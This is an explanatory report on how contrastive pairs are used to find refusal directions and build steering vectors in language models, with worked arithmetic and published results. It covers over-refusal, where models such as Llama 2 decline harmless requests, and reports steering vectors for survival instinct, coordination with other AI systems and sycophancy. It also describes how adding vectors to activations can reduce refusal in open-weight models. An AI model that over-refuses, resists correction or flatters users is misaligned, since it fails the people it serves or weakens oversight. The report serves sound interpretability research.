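# Contrastive response pairs and refusal directions in language models

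## Refusal, activations and matched pairs

A large language model learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants also train them to decline some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. To study what happens inside a model when it declines, researchers often use contrastive pairs, which are pairs of texts chosen to differ in one attribute, such as refusing or helping, and to match in everything else. Comparing the model's internal numbers on the two texts can show where the model represents that attribute. Researchers can also use the comparison to find a refusal direction, a line along which changing those numbers makes the model refuse more or less.

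In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 7B IT, a chat model from Google, to list three benefits of yoga for physical health. It listed them, starting with flexibility and strength. When the researchers repeated the question while adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal calculations, it declined, on the ground that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The question and what the model had learned in training were the same both times, and chance played no part because the researchers took the model's most probable continuation at every step. The difference between the answer and the refusal must therefore lie in the numbers that the model computes between reading the question and writing its reply.

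### Tokens, layers and activations

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B, a Meta model often used in this research, each list has 4,096 numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in that model.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer reads a token's list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. Attention first adds information from earlier tokens, and then a small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token's list separately and adds its output. Layer 20 therefore reads the sum of the starting list and everything the earlier layers have added.

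An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one token and one layer. Activations differ from parameters, which are the numbers that training sets (Llama-2-7B has about 7 billion) and stay the same from one conversation to the next. The model computes new activations for every text. Steering, as in the yoga experiment, changes activations while the model runs, without changing the parameters.

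After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. A refusal therefore starts as a choice of one opening token over another, such as "Sorry" over "Sure". *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) examined this choice in cases where models wrongly refused harmless questions. Tokens that would have begun a proper answer were still among the candidates, but the model kept failing to select them. This suggests that the model is often close to giving a helpful reply, and that a fairly small change in the activations might be enough to produce one.

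Researchers also have to choose which token's activations to read. Chat software puts a few marker tokens between the user's request and the model's reply. Arditi and colleagues read the activations at these tokens, when the model has processed the whole request but has not started its answer.

### Directions and projection

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a fixed line through that space, which researchers write as a vector of 4,096 numbers scaled to length 1. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions, so that the more strongly a text expresses a concept, the further its activation lies along that concept's direction. Arditi and colleagues cite studies of directions for concepts including truth, humour, sentiment and harmlessness.

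The projection of an activation onto a direction measures how far the activation lies along that direction. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. For example, the projection of the activation (2, 1) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The activation (4, −3) is more than twice as long, but its projection is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, so it has no component along this direction.

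The same arithmetic applies to changing an activation. Adding three times the direction to (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4), and the projection rises from 2.0 to 5.0. The component at right angles to the direction does not change. Directions are attractive as a means of control because, in principle, they can increase one attribute and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Only experiments can show whether the attributes in a real model are at right angles to one another.

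To call a direction a refusal direction, researchers need to show that moving activations along it changes how often the model refuses. Computing a direction isn't enough, because if a model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, any list of 4,096 numbers defines a direction, and every activation has some projection onto it.

### How chat models come to refuse

Models do not start out refusing unsafe requests. In *XSTest*, a set of test questions about refusal, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) cite OpenAI's observation that an early version of GPT-4 responded helpfully even to unsafe prompts, so OpenAI had to train later versions to refuse. They also found that an early chat model from the French company Mistral complied with even the most unsafe requests. Mistral then added a note to the release saying it had deliberately left the model unmoderated.

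Models learn to refuse during fine-tuning, a later round of training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. In the simplest form, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and other requests with helpful answers, then adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. Alternatively, in preference optimisation, they collect judgements about which of two answers is better and train the model towards the preferred one. Arditi and colleagues studied both kinds of model, classing the Qwen and Yi chat models as trained on examples, and Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 as trained by preference optimisation.

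The judgements can come from people or from other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection" and describes fine-tuning towards the values in a written constitution. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), two models judge answers to harmless prompts. One scores helpfulness, the other (GPT-5-mini) checks whether the answer is a refusal, and the training reward is the average of the two.

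Some replies are hard for the judges to classify as refusals or answers. Röttger and colleagues needed a category of partial refusal for replies that first declined and then answered anyway. Human raters for *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) were told to count a reply as a refusal if it looked helpful but held back the core of what the user wanted. The wording of refusals also varies between models. In a sample of 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% consisted of the same apology and statement that the model can't assist. Newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons.

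A well-known side effect of training a model to refuse is over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, usually ones that look like harmful requests on the surface. The standard example, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) also uses, is a question about how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. Of the 250 safe questions in *XSTest*, Llama 2 fully refused 38% and partly refused another 21.6%. It did worst on the 25 questions that were safe only because of their setting, such as how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft, and fully refused 24 of them. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to oversensitivity to particular words.

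Those figures describe a model from 2023, and the problem has since shrunk considerably, at least at the leading companies. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmless requests about sensitive subjects in seven languages. The model refused 0% of them without a system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation) and 0.34% with the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer site. The drop from 38% to almost nothing overstates the progress by an unknown amount, because the two sets of questions differ and those in *XSTest* are designed to be tricky.

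The system prompt also affected refusals in the older results. Removing it cut Llama 2's full refusals from 38% to 14%, and adding a protective one to the Mistral model raised them from 0.8% to 9.6%. The parameters stayed the same in both cases. Changing the prompt altered the activations, which changed how often the model refused.

A model can over-refuse even when its training examples all carry the right answers. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on gradients. A gradient is the list of small parameter changes that would make a given answer more probable. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from harmful requests closely resembled one another, so in training they added up to a strong push in a few directions. The researchers then took harmless requests that models tend to refuse and computed two gradients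 for each, one for the correct helpful answer and one for a refusal that the training data never contained. The push from the harmful requests was more similar to the refusal gradient. Teaching the model to refuse harmful requests would therefore also teach it, to some degree, to refuse harmless ones that resemble them.

The same researchers plotted activations at the last token of each request. At layer 13, the harmful requests and the wrongly refused ones formed visibly separate groups, but the groups increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. Such a plot reduces thousands of numbers to a few, so groups that overlap in it may still be separate in the full space. The result still suggests that Llama 2 represents a difference between the two kinds of request partway through its layers but then makes poor use of it.

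### Three kinds of pair

Research on refusal uses three kinds of contrastive pair, and their names are easy to mix up.

A prompt pair consists of two requests. Röttger and colleagues made theirs by editing a safe question as little as possible until it became unsafe, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". Many studies match prompts far more loosely. Arditi and colleagues compared 128 harmful instructions from several safety test sets with 128 harmless ones from a general collection, so the two groups also differed in topic and style.

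A response pair keeps the request fixed and varies the answer. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) shows a small Qwen model declining to analyse the differences between nuclear fission and fusion because it was under a standing instruction to refuse everything. That refusal and an ordinary explanation of fission and fusion form a response pair. Nothing in the pair is harmful, so any difference in the activations can't come from the model's reaction to a dangerous topic.

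A response pair becomes a preference pair, which can be used in training, when someone marks which answer is better. For example, when asked where to buy a can of coke, Llama 2 replied with a lecture about illegal substances. Developers could pair that reply with an answer that names a supermarket and mark the second answer as better. The mark depends on the request, so if the user had asked where to buy cocaine, the developers would have marked the refusal as better.

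All three follow the reasoning of a controlled experiment, in which researchers vary one thing, hold everything else fixed, and attribute any difference that remains to it. The yoga experiment is a very clean case because the researchers varied only the numbers they added. Pairs of texts always differ in other ways too. For example, a refusal is usually shorter than an answer and often opens with an apology. Researchers average over many pairs to cancel out accidental differences, but this can't remove a difference that runs through the whole set. If nearly every refusal opens with the same apology, as GPT-4o's did, the comparison may capture the apology as well as the refusal.

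### Hosted and open-weight models

All of this requires access to a model's activations, and for many of the best-known models only the developer has it. Hosted models, such as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude models, run on the developer's or a partner's computers, and users send text and get text back. Open-weight models, such as Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen, have parameters that anyone can download and alter. Whoever runs a copy can read and change every activation.

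In a hosted service, part of refusal also happens outside the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an earlier version of Fable launched with safeguards that passed queries on some topics to a less capable model. These safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes caught harmless requests. A harmless request can thus go unanswered even though the model itself would have answered it, and a refusal direction is irrelevant to such cases.

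The system prompt also helps prevent harmful responses. With its outside safeguards switched off, Claude Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, and to 99.53% on the consumer site. Safeguards and system prompts stay with whoever runs the service. A downloaded model has only the refusals trained into its parameters, which its new owner can change. Arditi and his colleagues could run the yoga experiment because Google had published Gemma's parameters, but nobody outside Anthropic and the partners that host its models could run it on Claude.

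## Training on texts edited to change one attribute

Researchers used contrastive pairs to improve classifiers before using them to study refusal. A classifier is a program that gives each text a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. It learns from labelled examples and can pick up any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns unrelated to what the label means. Counterfactual data augmentation is a way to stop those unrelated patterns from predicting the label. People edit each text just enough to reverse its label, and the classifier trains on both versions.

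### Genre and sentiment in film reviews

If the reviewers in some collection liked most of the romantic films and disliked most of the horror films, a classifier could score quite well by treating the word "horror" as evidence of a negative review. This correlation is spurious, because changing a film's genre would not in itself turn a negative review into a positive one. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, point out that standard statistical learning can't distinguish such patterns from meaningful ones, because both improve predictions. When they trained a simple classifier on reviews from the film site IMDb, the words that counted most towards a positive label included "romantic", "my" and "has", and those that counted most towards a negative label included "horror", "script" and "minutes".

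The researchers sampled 2,500 IMDb reviews, half of them positive, leaving out the longest fifth to keep the editing manageable. Two workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, edited each review. Their instructions were to make the opposite label apply, keep the review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in a comment about a scene in a sports film and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Others inserted adjectives such as "predictable", or put quotation marks around praise to make it sarcastic. The researchers checked the results by hand, rejected about 2%, and kept one edited version of each review.

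The editors had no reason to change the genre, so a review that mentioned horror still mentioned it after the edit, but with the opposite label. In the combined set of original and edited reviews, the word "horror" therefore did not predict the label. The same was true of anything else the editors left alone, so the researchers didn't need to identify genre or any other accidental pattern beforehand.

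The main results come from a recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time. Transformers have since largely replaced such networks. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,700 edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both sets (3,400) | 81.7% | 92.0% |
| 3,400 originals | 80.4% | 59.6% |
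| 19,000 originals | 86.3% | 68.0% |

The network trained only on original reviews did little better than guessing on reviews edited to change only their sentiment. Training on both versions fixed this. The last two rows show that having more data can't explain the improvement, since a network trained on 19,000 original reviews still did far worse on the edited ones than the network trained on both versions.

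Compared with training on the same number of original reviews, training on both versions also raised the network's accuracy on texts that no one had edited, from 65.9% to 82.7% on Amazon product reviews and from 78.0% to 86.2% on Yelp reviews. These gains suggest that the network had learned more than the editors' habits, which could have helped it on the edited test reviews because the same pool of workers wrote the edited reviews for training and testing. The edits did leave traces, and BERT, an early transformer from Google, could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. But the workers had turned positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive, so these traces appeared equally often under both labels and couldn't predict sentiment on their own.

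BERT had less need of training on edited reviews. After training on the 1,700 originals, it scored 87.4% on original reviews and 82.2% on edited ones. Kaushik and colleagues suggested that the much larger body of text used to pretrain BERT contained many exceptions to the accidental patterns.

### Incomplete edits

Later attempts to use edited data had mixed results, and on some tasks edited data worked no better than ordinary data. Joshi and He (2021) explained this with a simple linear model in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*.

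In the model, a text is a list of numerical features, and its label *y* is +1 or −1. Robust features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while the relation between spurious features and the label can change from one collection of texts to another. In the training data, the robust features average *y*μ_r and the spurious ones *y*μ_s, with random noise around both. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and sums the results, and training picks the weights that bring the sum closest to the label. Because both groups of features follow the same formula in the training data, the classifier gives weight to both.

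An ideal edit moves every robust feature from its average under one label to its average under the other, a shift of −2*y*μ_r, and leaves the spurious features unchanged. Each spurious value then occurs equally often with both labels, so the classifier gives the spurious features zero weight and relies only on the robust ones.

An incomplete edit changes only some of the robust features. Suppose a positive review has three features (its adjectives, its star rating and its genre), each equal to +1. An editor who changes only the adjectives produces a version with features (−1, +1, +1) and label −1. What the classifier can learn about each feature from this pair is measured by the product of feature and label, averaged over the two versions. This average is (1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1)) / 2 = 1 for the adjectives, but (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 2 = 0 for both the star rating and the genre. The pair therefore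 makes the star rating look as uninformative as the genre, even though a rating is strong evidence of what the reviewer thought.

Joshi and He proved that training with incomplete edits can be worse than training with none. They analyzed a case in which the spurious features are as informative in training as all the robust features together, but are unrelated to the label in new texts. If the edits cover only a third of the robust signal, for instance, the classifier ends up further from the ideal one than if it had been trained without edited texts.

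To look for the same effect in real data, they turned to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. In their example, the first sentence describes a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second sentence, that the two children are eating something, follows from it. An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" in the second sentence. If editors always change the verb, a classifier can learn to ignore the number.

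Kaushik and colleagues had also collected edits for this task, and Joshi and He sorted them into six types, including insertions, replaced words, changed numbers and added or removed negation. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 700 original examples and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with a baseline trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for the baseline. But it did worse than the baseline on replaced words (67.8% compared with 75.2%) and on negation (55.0% compared with 69.3%).

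Training on edits that replaced whole phrases, a broad category that overlaps with several others, still carried over fairly well to other types of edit. On a second dataset, of yes-or-no questions, training on one type of edit often helped with the others, but only 683 of that dataset's 9,427 training examples were edited. The damage to a classifier seems to depend on how narrow the edits are and how much ordinary data accompanies them.

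With the training set fixed at 1,400 examples, including more types of edit clearly improved accuracy on a different collection of sentences. Collecting more edits helped less. Training on edited data worked better than training on ordinary data only with fewer than about 2,000 examples, presumably because additional ordinary texts contain new features while editors repeat themselves.

The editors' habits also strengthened an existing spurious correlation. Adding "no" or "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction, so negation words predicted contradiction more strongly in the edited data than in the original. On test examples with a negation word but no contradiction, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data.

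Researchers responded by making the edits more varied. *CORE* (2022) guided the edits with passages retrieved from a large collection of text. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Howard, Singer and colleagues dropped minimal edits and had a language model write a new sentence with the opposite sentiment that kept the main concepts of the original. In most of their tests outside film reviews, these looser rewrites made better training data than the edits by Kaushik's workers, though they still had to be fairly similar to the originals to be useful.

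### Edits written by language models

Language models can now do the editing. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes a method in which a language model drafts a small edit meant to reverse a text's label, and a separate classifier then labels the result. If the label hasn't changed, the language model tries again with feedback, such as the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced the classifier, or a written critique. The process stops at the first success because further revisions sometimes undid it. With OLMo 2 7B, a small open-weight model, more than 96% of the edited IMDb reviews changed the classifier's label, compared with 58.5% when the same model was given a single direct instruction.

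The researchers then trained classifiers on the edits. For film reviews, the best version of the method did about as well as human editors. A classifier trained on its edits reached 93.1% accuracy on original reviews and 90.1% on human-edited ones. Training on human edits gave 92.7% and 91.3%, and training without edits gave 77.9% and 50.1%. The method did much worse on natural language inference, where human edits to the second sentence raised accuracy from 40.9% to 58.4%, but the model's edits to the same sentence left accuracy between 37.5% and 44.1%.

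One possible reason is that the process checks whether a classifier's label has changed, not whether the correct label has changed. If the classifier relies on negation words, an edit can pass the check by adding one.

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used GPT-5-mini to edit the first sentence and a panel of language models to check the meaning of the result, discarding any edit on which the panel disagreed. After training, a small classifier labelled both members of a pair correctly 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%. This figure may overstate the method's benefit because the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs.

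Language models also produce the pairs for research on refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues had a model write five refusals and five compliant answers to each request, and used a judge model to select 200 response pairs. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) matches requests in sets of four.

### Two requirements for contrastive pairs

The linear model implies two requirements for contrastive pairs. The two texts in each pair must differ only in the attribute, or any other differences must at least not be consistent across the set. The set must also cover the many ways the attribute can vary. Both requirements apply whether the pairs are for training a model or for comparing its activations.

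Response pairs often fail the first requirement because refusals tend to be short and apologetic. In the fission and fusion pair, for example, the refusal might be a one-line apology and the answer a 200-word explanation. In the linear model, such an edit changes the spurious features along with the robust one, and adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't help.

An edit meant to change one attribute can also shorten the answer to a single sentence, such as "fission splits heavy nuclei and fusion joins light ones", or add an opening apology, perhaps for an earlier mistake. Software can easily enforce a limit on length. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus change only the gender of the person in a short biography, and discarded any rewrite with less than 0.75 or more than 1.30 times as many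 words as the original. They did the reverse of Kaushik, changing the spurious feature (gender) and keeping the label (occupation).

Other differences are harder to remove. An answer about fission contains facts about fission that a refusal lacks. Where researchers can't match the texts within each pair, they can try to balance the whole set, so that some refusals are longer than the answers and some answers apologise. Kaushik's data had this kind of balance, since the traces of editing appeared under both labels. Preference pairs have the same problem, because clearer answers are often longer. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) counter it in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* by adding pairs marked as ties.

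Using one short, unapologetic refusal throughout and matching every answer to it would be the simplest way to meet the first requirement, but it would not meet the second. Real refusals are more varied. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* sorts them by the reason they give: none, a lack of ability, the model's own rules, or the wrongness of the request. Some contain no explicit refusal and only offer something safer. A classifier trained only on the short refusal might learn to recognise its opening words, and would then miss a reply that explains the danger and suggests an alternative.

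Adding those other refusals makes matching harder again, because each kind needs its own kind of matching answer and a single template can't supply them all. A refusal on ethical grounds tends to contain moral vocabulary, so its partner should discuss the ethics of the request and still help. A refusal that suggests an alternative needs a partner that answers the question and then also suggests one.

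## Turning pairs into a steering vector by averaging

The simplest way to use contrastive pairs on a model is to run every text through it, record the activations, average them separately for each side of the pairs, and subtract one average from the other. Researchers call the result the difference of means and use it as a steering vector by adding it to the activations while the model runs.

### Computing the difference of means

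Given *N* response pairs, researchers pick one layer and one token, such as the last token of the answer, and record the activation there for every text. If the refusals have activations r₁ to r_N and the compliant answers c₁ to c_N, the difference of means is

*v* = (r₁ + … + r_N) / *N* − (c₁ + … + c_N) / *N*.

In a two-dimensional example, three refusals might have the activations (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), and their compliant partners (1, 1), (2, 3) and (0, 2). The refusals average (5, 2) and the compliant answers average (1, 2), so the difference of means is (4, 0). Within each group, the second coordinate varies as much as the first, but its average is the same in both groups, so it cancels.

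Researchers can also subtract within each pair first, which gives (3, 0), (3, 0) and (6, 0), and then average these differences to get (4, 0) again. The two methods always give the same result, because both add up all the refusals, subtract all the compliant answers and divide by *N*. For the same reason, it doesn't matter which refusal is paired with which answer. Pairing (4, 1) with (0, 2), (5, 3) with (1, 1) and (6, 2) with (2, 3) changes the differences to (4, −1), (4, 2) and (4, −1), but their average is still (4, 0).

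Pairing therefore affects the vector only by determining which texts are averaged. If every refusal is paired with an answer to the same question, such as one about fission, both averages cover the same topics in the same proportions.

Averaging can't cancel a difference that runs through all the pairs. Suppose the compliant answers are also longer than the refusals, and the extra length lowers their second coordinate by 2. Their activations become (1, −1), (2, 1) and (0, 0), with an average of (1, 0), and the difference of means becomes (4, 2). The vector tilts by about 27 degrees, so adding it to an activation would change both refusal and whatever the second coordinate represents. Balancing the set for length would remove the tilt. If just one refusal and one compliant answer were long, both averages would fall by 2/3 in the second coordinate and the vector would return to (4, 0).

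### Adding the vector while the model runs

To steer a model, researchers replace the activation *h* at the chosen layer with *h* + α*v*, where the multiplier α sets the strength. With *v* = (4, 0) and α = 1, the compliant activation (1, 1) moves to (5, 1), which is close to the refusals. With α = 0.5, it moves to (3, 1), midway between the two groups. With α = −1, the refusing activation (5, 3) moves to (1, 3), among the compliant answers. The later layers process the changed activation as usual, and the software usually repeats the addition for each new token.

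A multiplier of 1 moves the average compliant activation exactly onto the average refusal activation. Researchers often rescale their vectors so that those for different behaviours have the same length, and a multiplier of 1 then no longer has this meaning. The same multiplier can also steer strongly at one layer and weakly at another, because activations tend to be longer in later layers. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports the added vector's length as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer.

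Steering adds the same vector whether or not the model would already refuse. An activation of (5, 2), already at the average for refusals, would move to (9, 2), well beyond any refusal in the example. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, found that this can make refusal less likely. They gave Llama 2 7B multiple-choice questions in which one option was a refusal. On questions where the model already favoured the refusal, adding the refusal vector lowered the probability of that option by an average of 33.5 percentage points. The same vector still gave the best results of the four vectors they compared over the full set of questions, because it helped so much on the others.

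Researchers usually find the best layer by trying many. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the shortcut of picking the layer where the two groups of activations are furthest apart relative to their spread. In the worked example, the projections onto the vector's direction are 4, 5 and 6 for the refusals and 1, 2 and 0 for the compliant answers. The averages are 4 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 1, so the separation is 4. Across five behaviours (refusal was not among them) and three models, steering at the layer with the greatest separation achieved a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer. Separation is thus a fairly good guide to where a vector will work.

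### Alternatives to the average

The difference of means has a simple mathematical justification. Im and Li looked for the single vector that, when added to each activation without the behaviour, brings the activations as close as possible to their partners with the behaviour. If closeness is measured by total squared distance, that vector is always the average difference. In the worked example, adding (4, 0) leaves squared distances of 1, 1 and 4, a total of 6. Adding (3, 0) would match two pairs exactly but leave a total of 9.

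A common alternative is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Some researchers apply it to the differences between paired activations. This can go badly wrong, because the differences may vary most along a direction unrelated to their average. With the second matching in the worked example, the differences were (4, −1), (4, 2) and (4, −1). They vary only in the second coordinate, so the first principal component is (0, 1), at right angles to the difference of means. Unlike the average, this method also depends on how the activations are paired. The original matching would have given (1, 0).

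Another option is to train a probe, a small classifier that separates the two groups of activations, and steer along the direction it uses. Im and Li found that probes often gave a vector with a similar direction to the difference of means but a much shorter length. On the multiple-choice refusal questions, the average probability of the refusing option was 87.5% when they steered with the difference of means, 79.2% with a probe and 64.5% with principal components. When the model wrote its own answers, however, the probe's vector had a larger effect than the difference of means on three of the seven behaviours they tested.

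Nora Belrose, writing for the research group EleutherAI, gives a different argument for the average. Researchers don't know exactly which direction a model uses to represent a concept, and their labels may only roughly match the model's representation of it. Suppose the model's reading of the concept is the projection of its activations onto an unknown direction β, and this reading predicts the researchers' labels at least slightly better than a constant guess. Then the reading must be higher, on average, for texts with the concept than for texts without it. So β has a positive projection onto the difference of means, and adding that difference to the activations always increases the model's reading of the concept.

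No other direction offers this guarantee. In the original example, β could be (1, −3). Adding (4, 0) raises the model's reading by 1 × 4 − 3 × 0 = 4, but adding the tilted vector (4, 2) changes it by 1 × 4 − 3 × 2 = −2, lowering it instead. Belrose proves that the difference of means has the best worst case of all directions. The proof assumes that the labels track the model's concept in the collected texts. If length distorts the comparison, the difference of means is itself (4, 2), and a model that used (1, −3) would violate this assumption. The argument therefore supports averaging only when the pairs are good.

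### From one pair to hundreds

Before chat models existed, researchers had made generated faces smile by adding a vector to an image model's internal numbers, and had solved analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed that a single pair of short texts could steer a language model. They called the method activation addition.

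Their best-known pair was "Love" and "Hate". They ran both words through the model, recorded the activations at one layer, subtracted those for "Hate" from those for "Love", and multiplied the difference by a chosen strength. They then added the resulting vector to the activations near the start of a new prompt. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love.

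They also tested the method on larger samples. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. The steered model also predicted sentences about weddings better, and other sentences hardly worse. Other effects were smaller. A vector meant to make Llama 3 less toxic lowered its average toxicity score only from 0.114 to 0.108.

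A steering vector made from a single pair, such as "Love" and "Hate", includes everything the model represents differently about the two words, such as their spelling and the phrases they usually appear in. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) noted that activation addition worked inconsistently across behaviours and was sensitive to the wording of prompts. Their method averages over hundreds of pairs. If the accidental differences are independent from pair to pair, averaging divides their effect by roughly the square root of the number of pairs. With the 408 pairs used for refusal, the effect would be about a twentieth of that in a single pair.

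Each of their pairs was the same multiple-choice question with two different answers, "(A)" and "(B)". For refusal, one option declined the request and the other complied. For example, one question asked how to plagiarise an essay without getting caught, and the options were to offer advice or to decline to support plagiarism. The researchers appended each letter in turn and recorded the activation there. Both texts contained the full wording of both options and differed only in the last letter, so they matched in length, topic and tone.

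The paired responses still differ in their answer letters. If the refusal were always option (A), the vector would include the difference between the letters. This difference cancels if the refusal appears equally often under each letter. Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations to check for this problem. In the early layers, the points grouped by letter. About a third of the way through the model, they also began to group by behaviour, and for refusal in Llama 2 7B this grouping appeared suddenly between layers 9 and 10.

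### Results for seven behaviours

Panickssery and colleagues built vectors for seven behaviours in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2: refusal, coordinating with other AI systems, accepting correction (corrigibility), making things up (hallucination), preferring small immediate rewards to larger later ones (myopic reward), a survival instinct, and agreeing with the user regardless of the truth (sycophancy). They held out 50 test questions for each behaviour and scored the model by the average probability it gave to the answer letter matching the behaviour.

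| Llama 2 13B, multiplier | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Six of the seven scores rose steadily with the multiplier. The exception was sycophancy, where subtracting the vector lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.56 and adding it also lowered the score, to 0.60.

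A system prompt could produce some of the same effect. Telling the 13B model to refuse every request raised its refusal score to 0.95, higher than with the vector alone, and adding the vector to the prompt lowered the score to 0.92. For the first five behaviours in the table, the prompt and the vector together gave a higher score than either did alone.

The researchers compared layers using the same 50 questions they used to report their results, which could make the effects look larger than they are. In a November 2026 retest, Raj avoided this by choosing the layer and strength on one set of questions and measuring the effect on another. The retest covered the same seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average shift in probability towards the intended answer was 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second, so the choice of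 settings had not inflated the result.

Raj also checked that the effect came from the pairs' labels. He swapped the two labels in a random half of the pairs, so that the differences largely cancelled, and rescaled the remaining vector to the original length. For each of the four models, the vectors from shuffled pairs had an average effect within about 0.01 of zero. Random vectors of the same length had no larger effect. Simply disturbing the activations therefore doesn't explain the results, at least on multiple-choice questions.

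### Comparison with fine-tuning

The same pairs can also serve as training data. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B on the multiple-choice questions, training one copy to pick the option that matched the behaviour and another to pick the opposite. On the test questions for refusal, fine-tuning changed the model's answers far more than steering did. The two copies gave the letter of the refusing option average probabilities of 1.00 and 0.00, while steering moved that average only between 0.42 and 0.89.

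The researchers then asked for ordinary written replies and had GPT-4 rate how strongly each one showed the behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 10. Fine-tuning affected these replies much less than it had affected the choice of letter. The copy trained to refuse had learned to pick the refusing letter every time, but its written replies scored only 5.34 for refusal, compared with 4.62 for the original model. The copy trained to comply scored 4.34.

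Combining steering with fine-tuning gave mixed results. For three of the seven behaviours, steering could push a fine-tuned model's written replies further in both directions. But adding the refusal vector to the copy trained to refuse lowered its score from 5.34 to 4.42. For sycophancy, the copy trained to agree with users scored 0.00 in writing, below the original model's 0.58. Steering the original model raised its score to 1.26.

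These results don't settle which method is better, because the researchers didn't tune the fine-tuning settings and said that better settings might have left less for steering to add. Computing a steering vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning took ten minutes on two. Training on preference pairs, discussed later in this report, can also produce steering vectors.

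### Lettered answers and written refusals

The written replies also revealed a problem with the refusal vector. The table below shows the results for Llama 2 7B without fine-tuning.

| Llama 2 7B, multiplier | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, lettered answers (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Refusal, written replies (0 to 10) | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| Sycophancy, lettered answers (0 to 1) | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
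| Sycophancy, written replies (0 to 10) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |

The refusal vector had a large effect on the choice of letter and almost none on written replies, although Panickssery and colleagues say that their method carried over to written text in all cases. The sycophancy vector steadily raised the score for written replies but not the score for lettered answers. For these two behaviours, at least, the lettered results predicted the model's written replies poorly.

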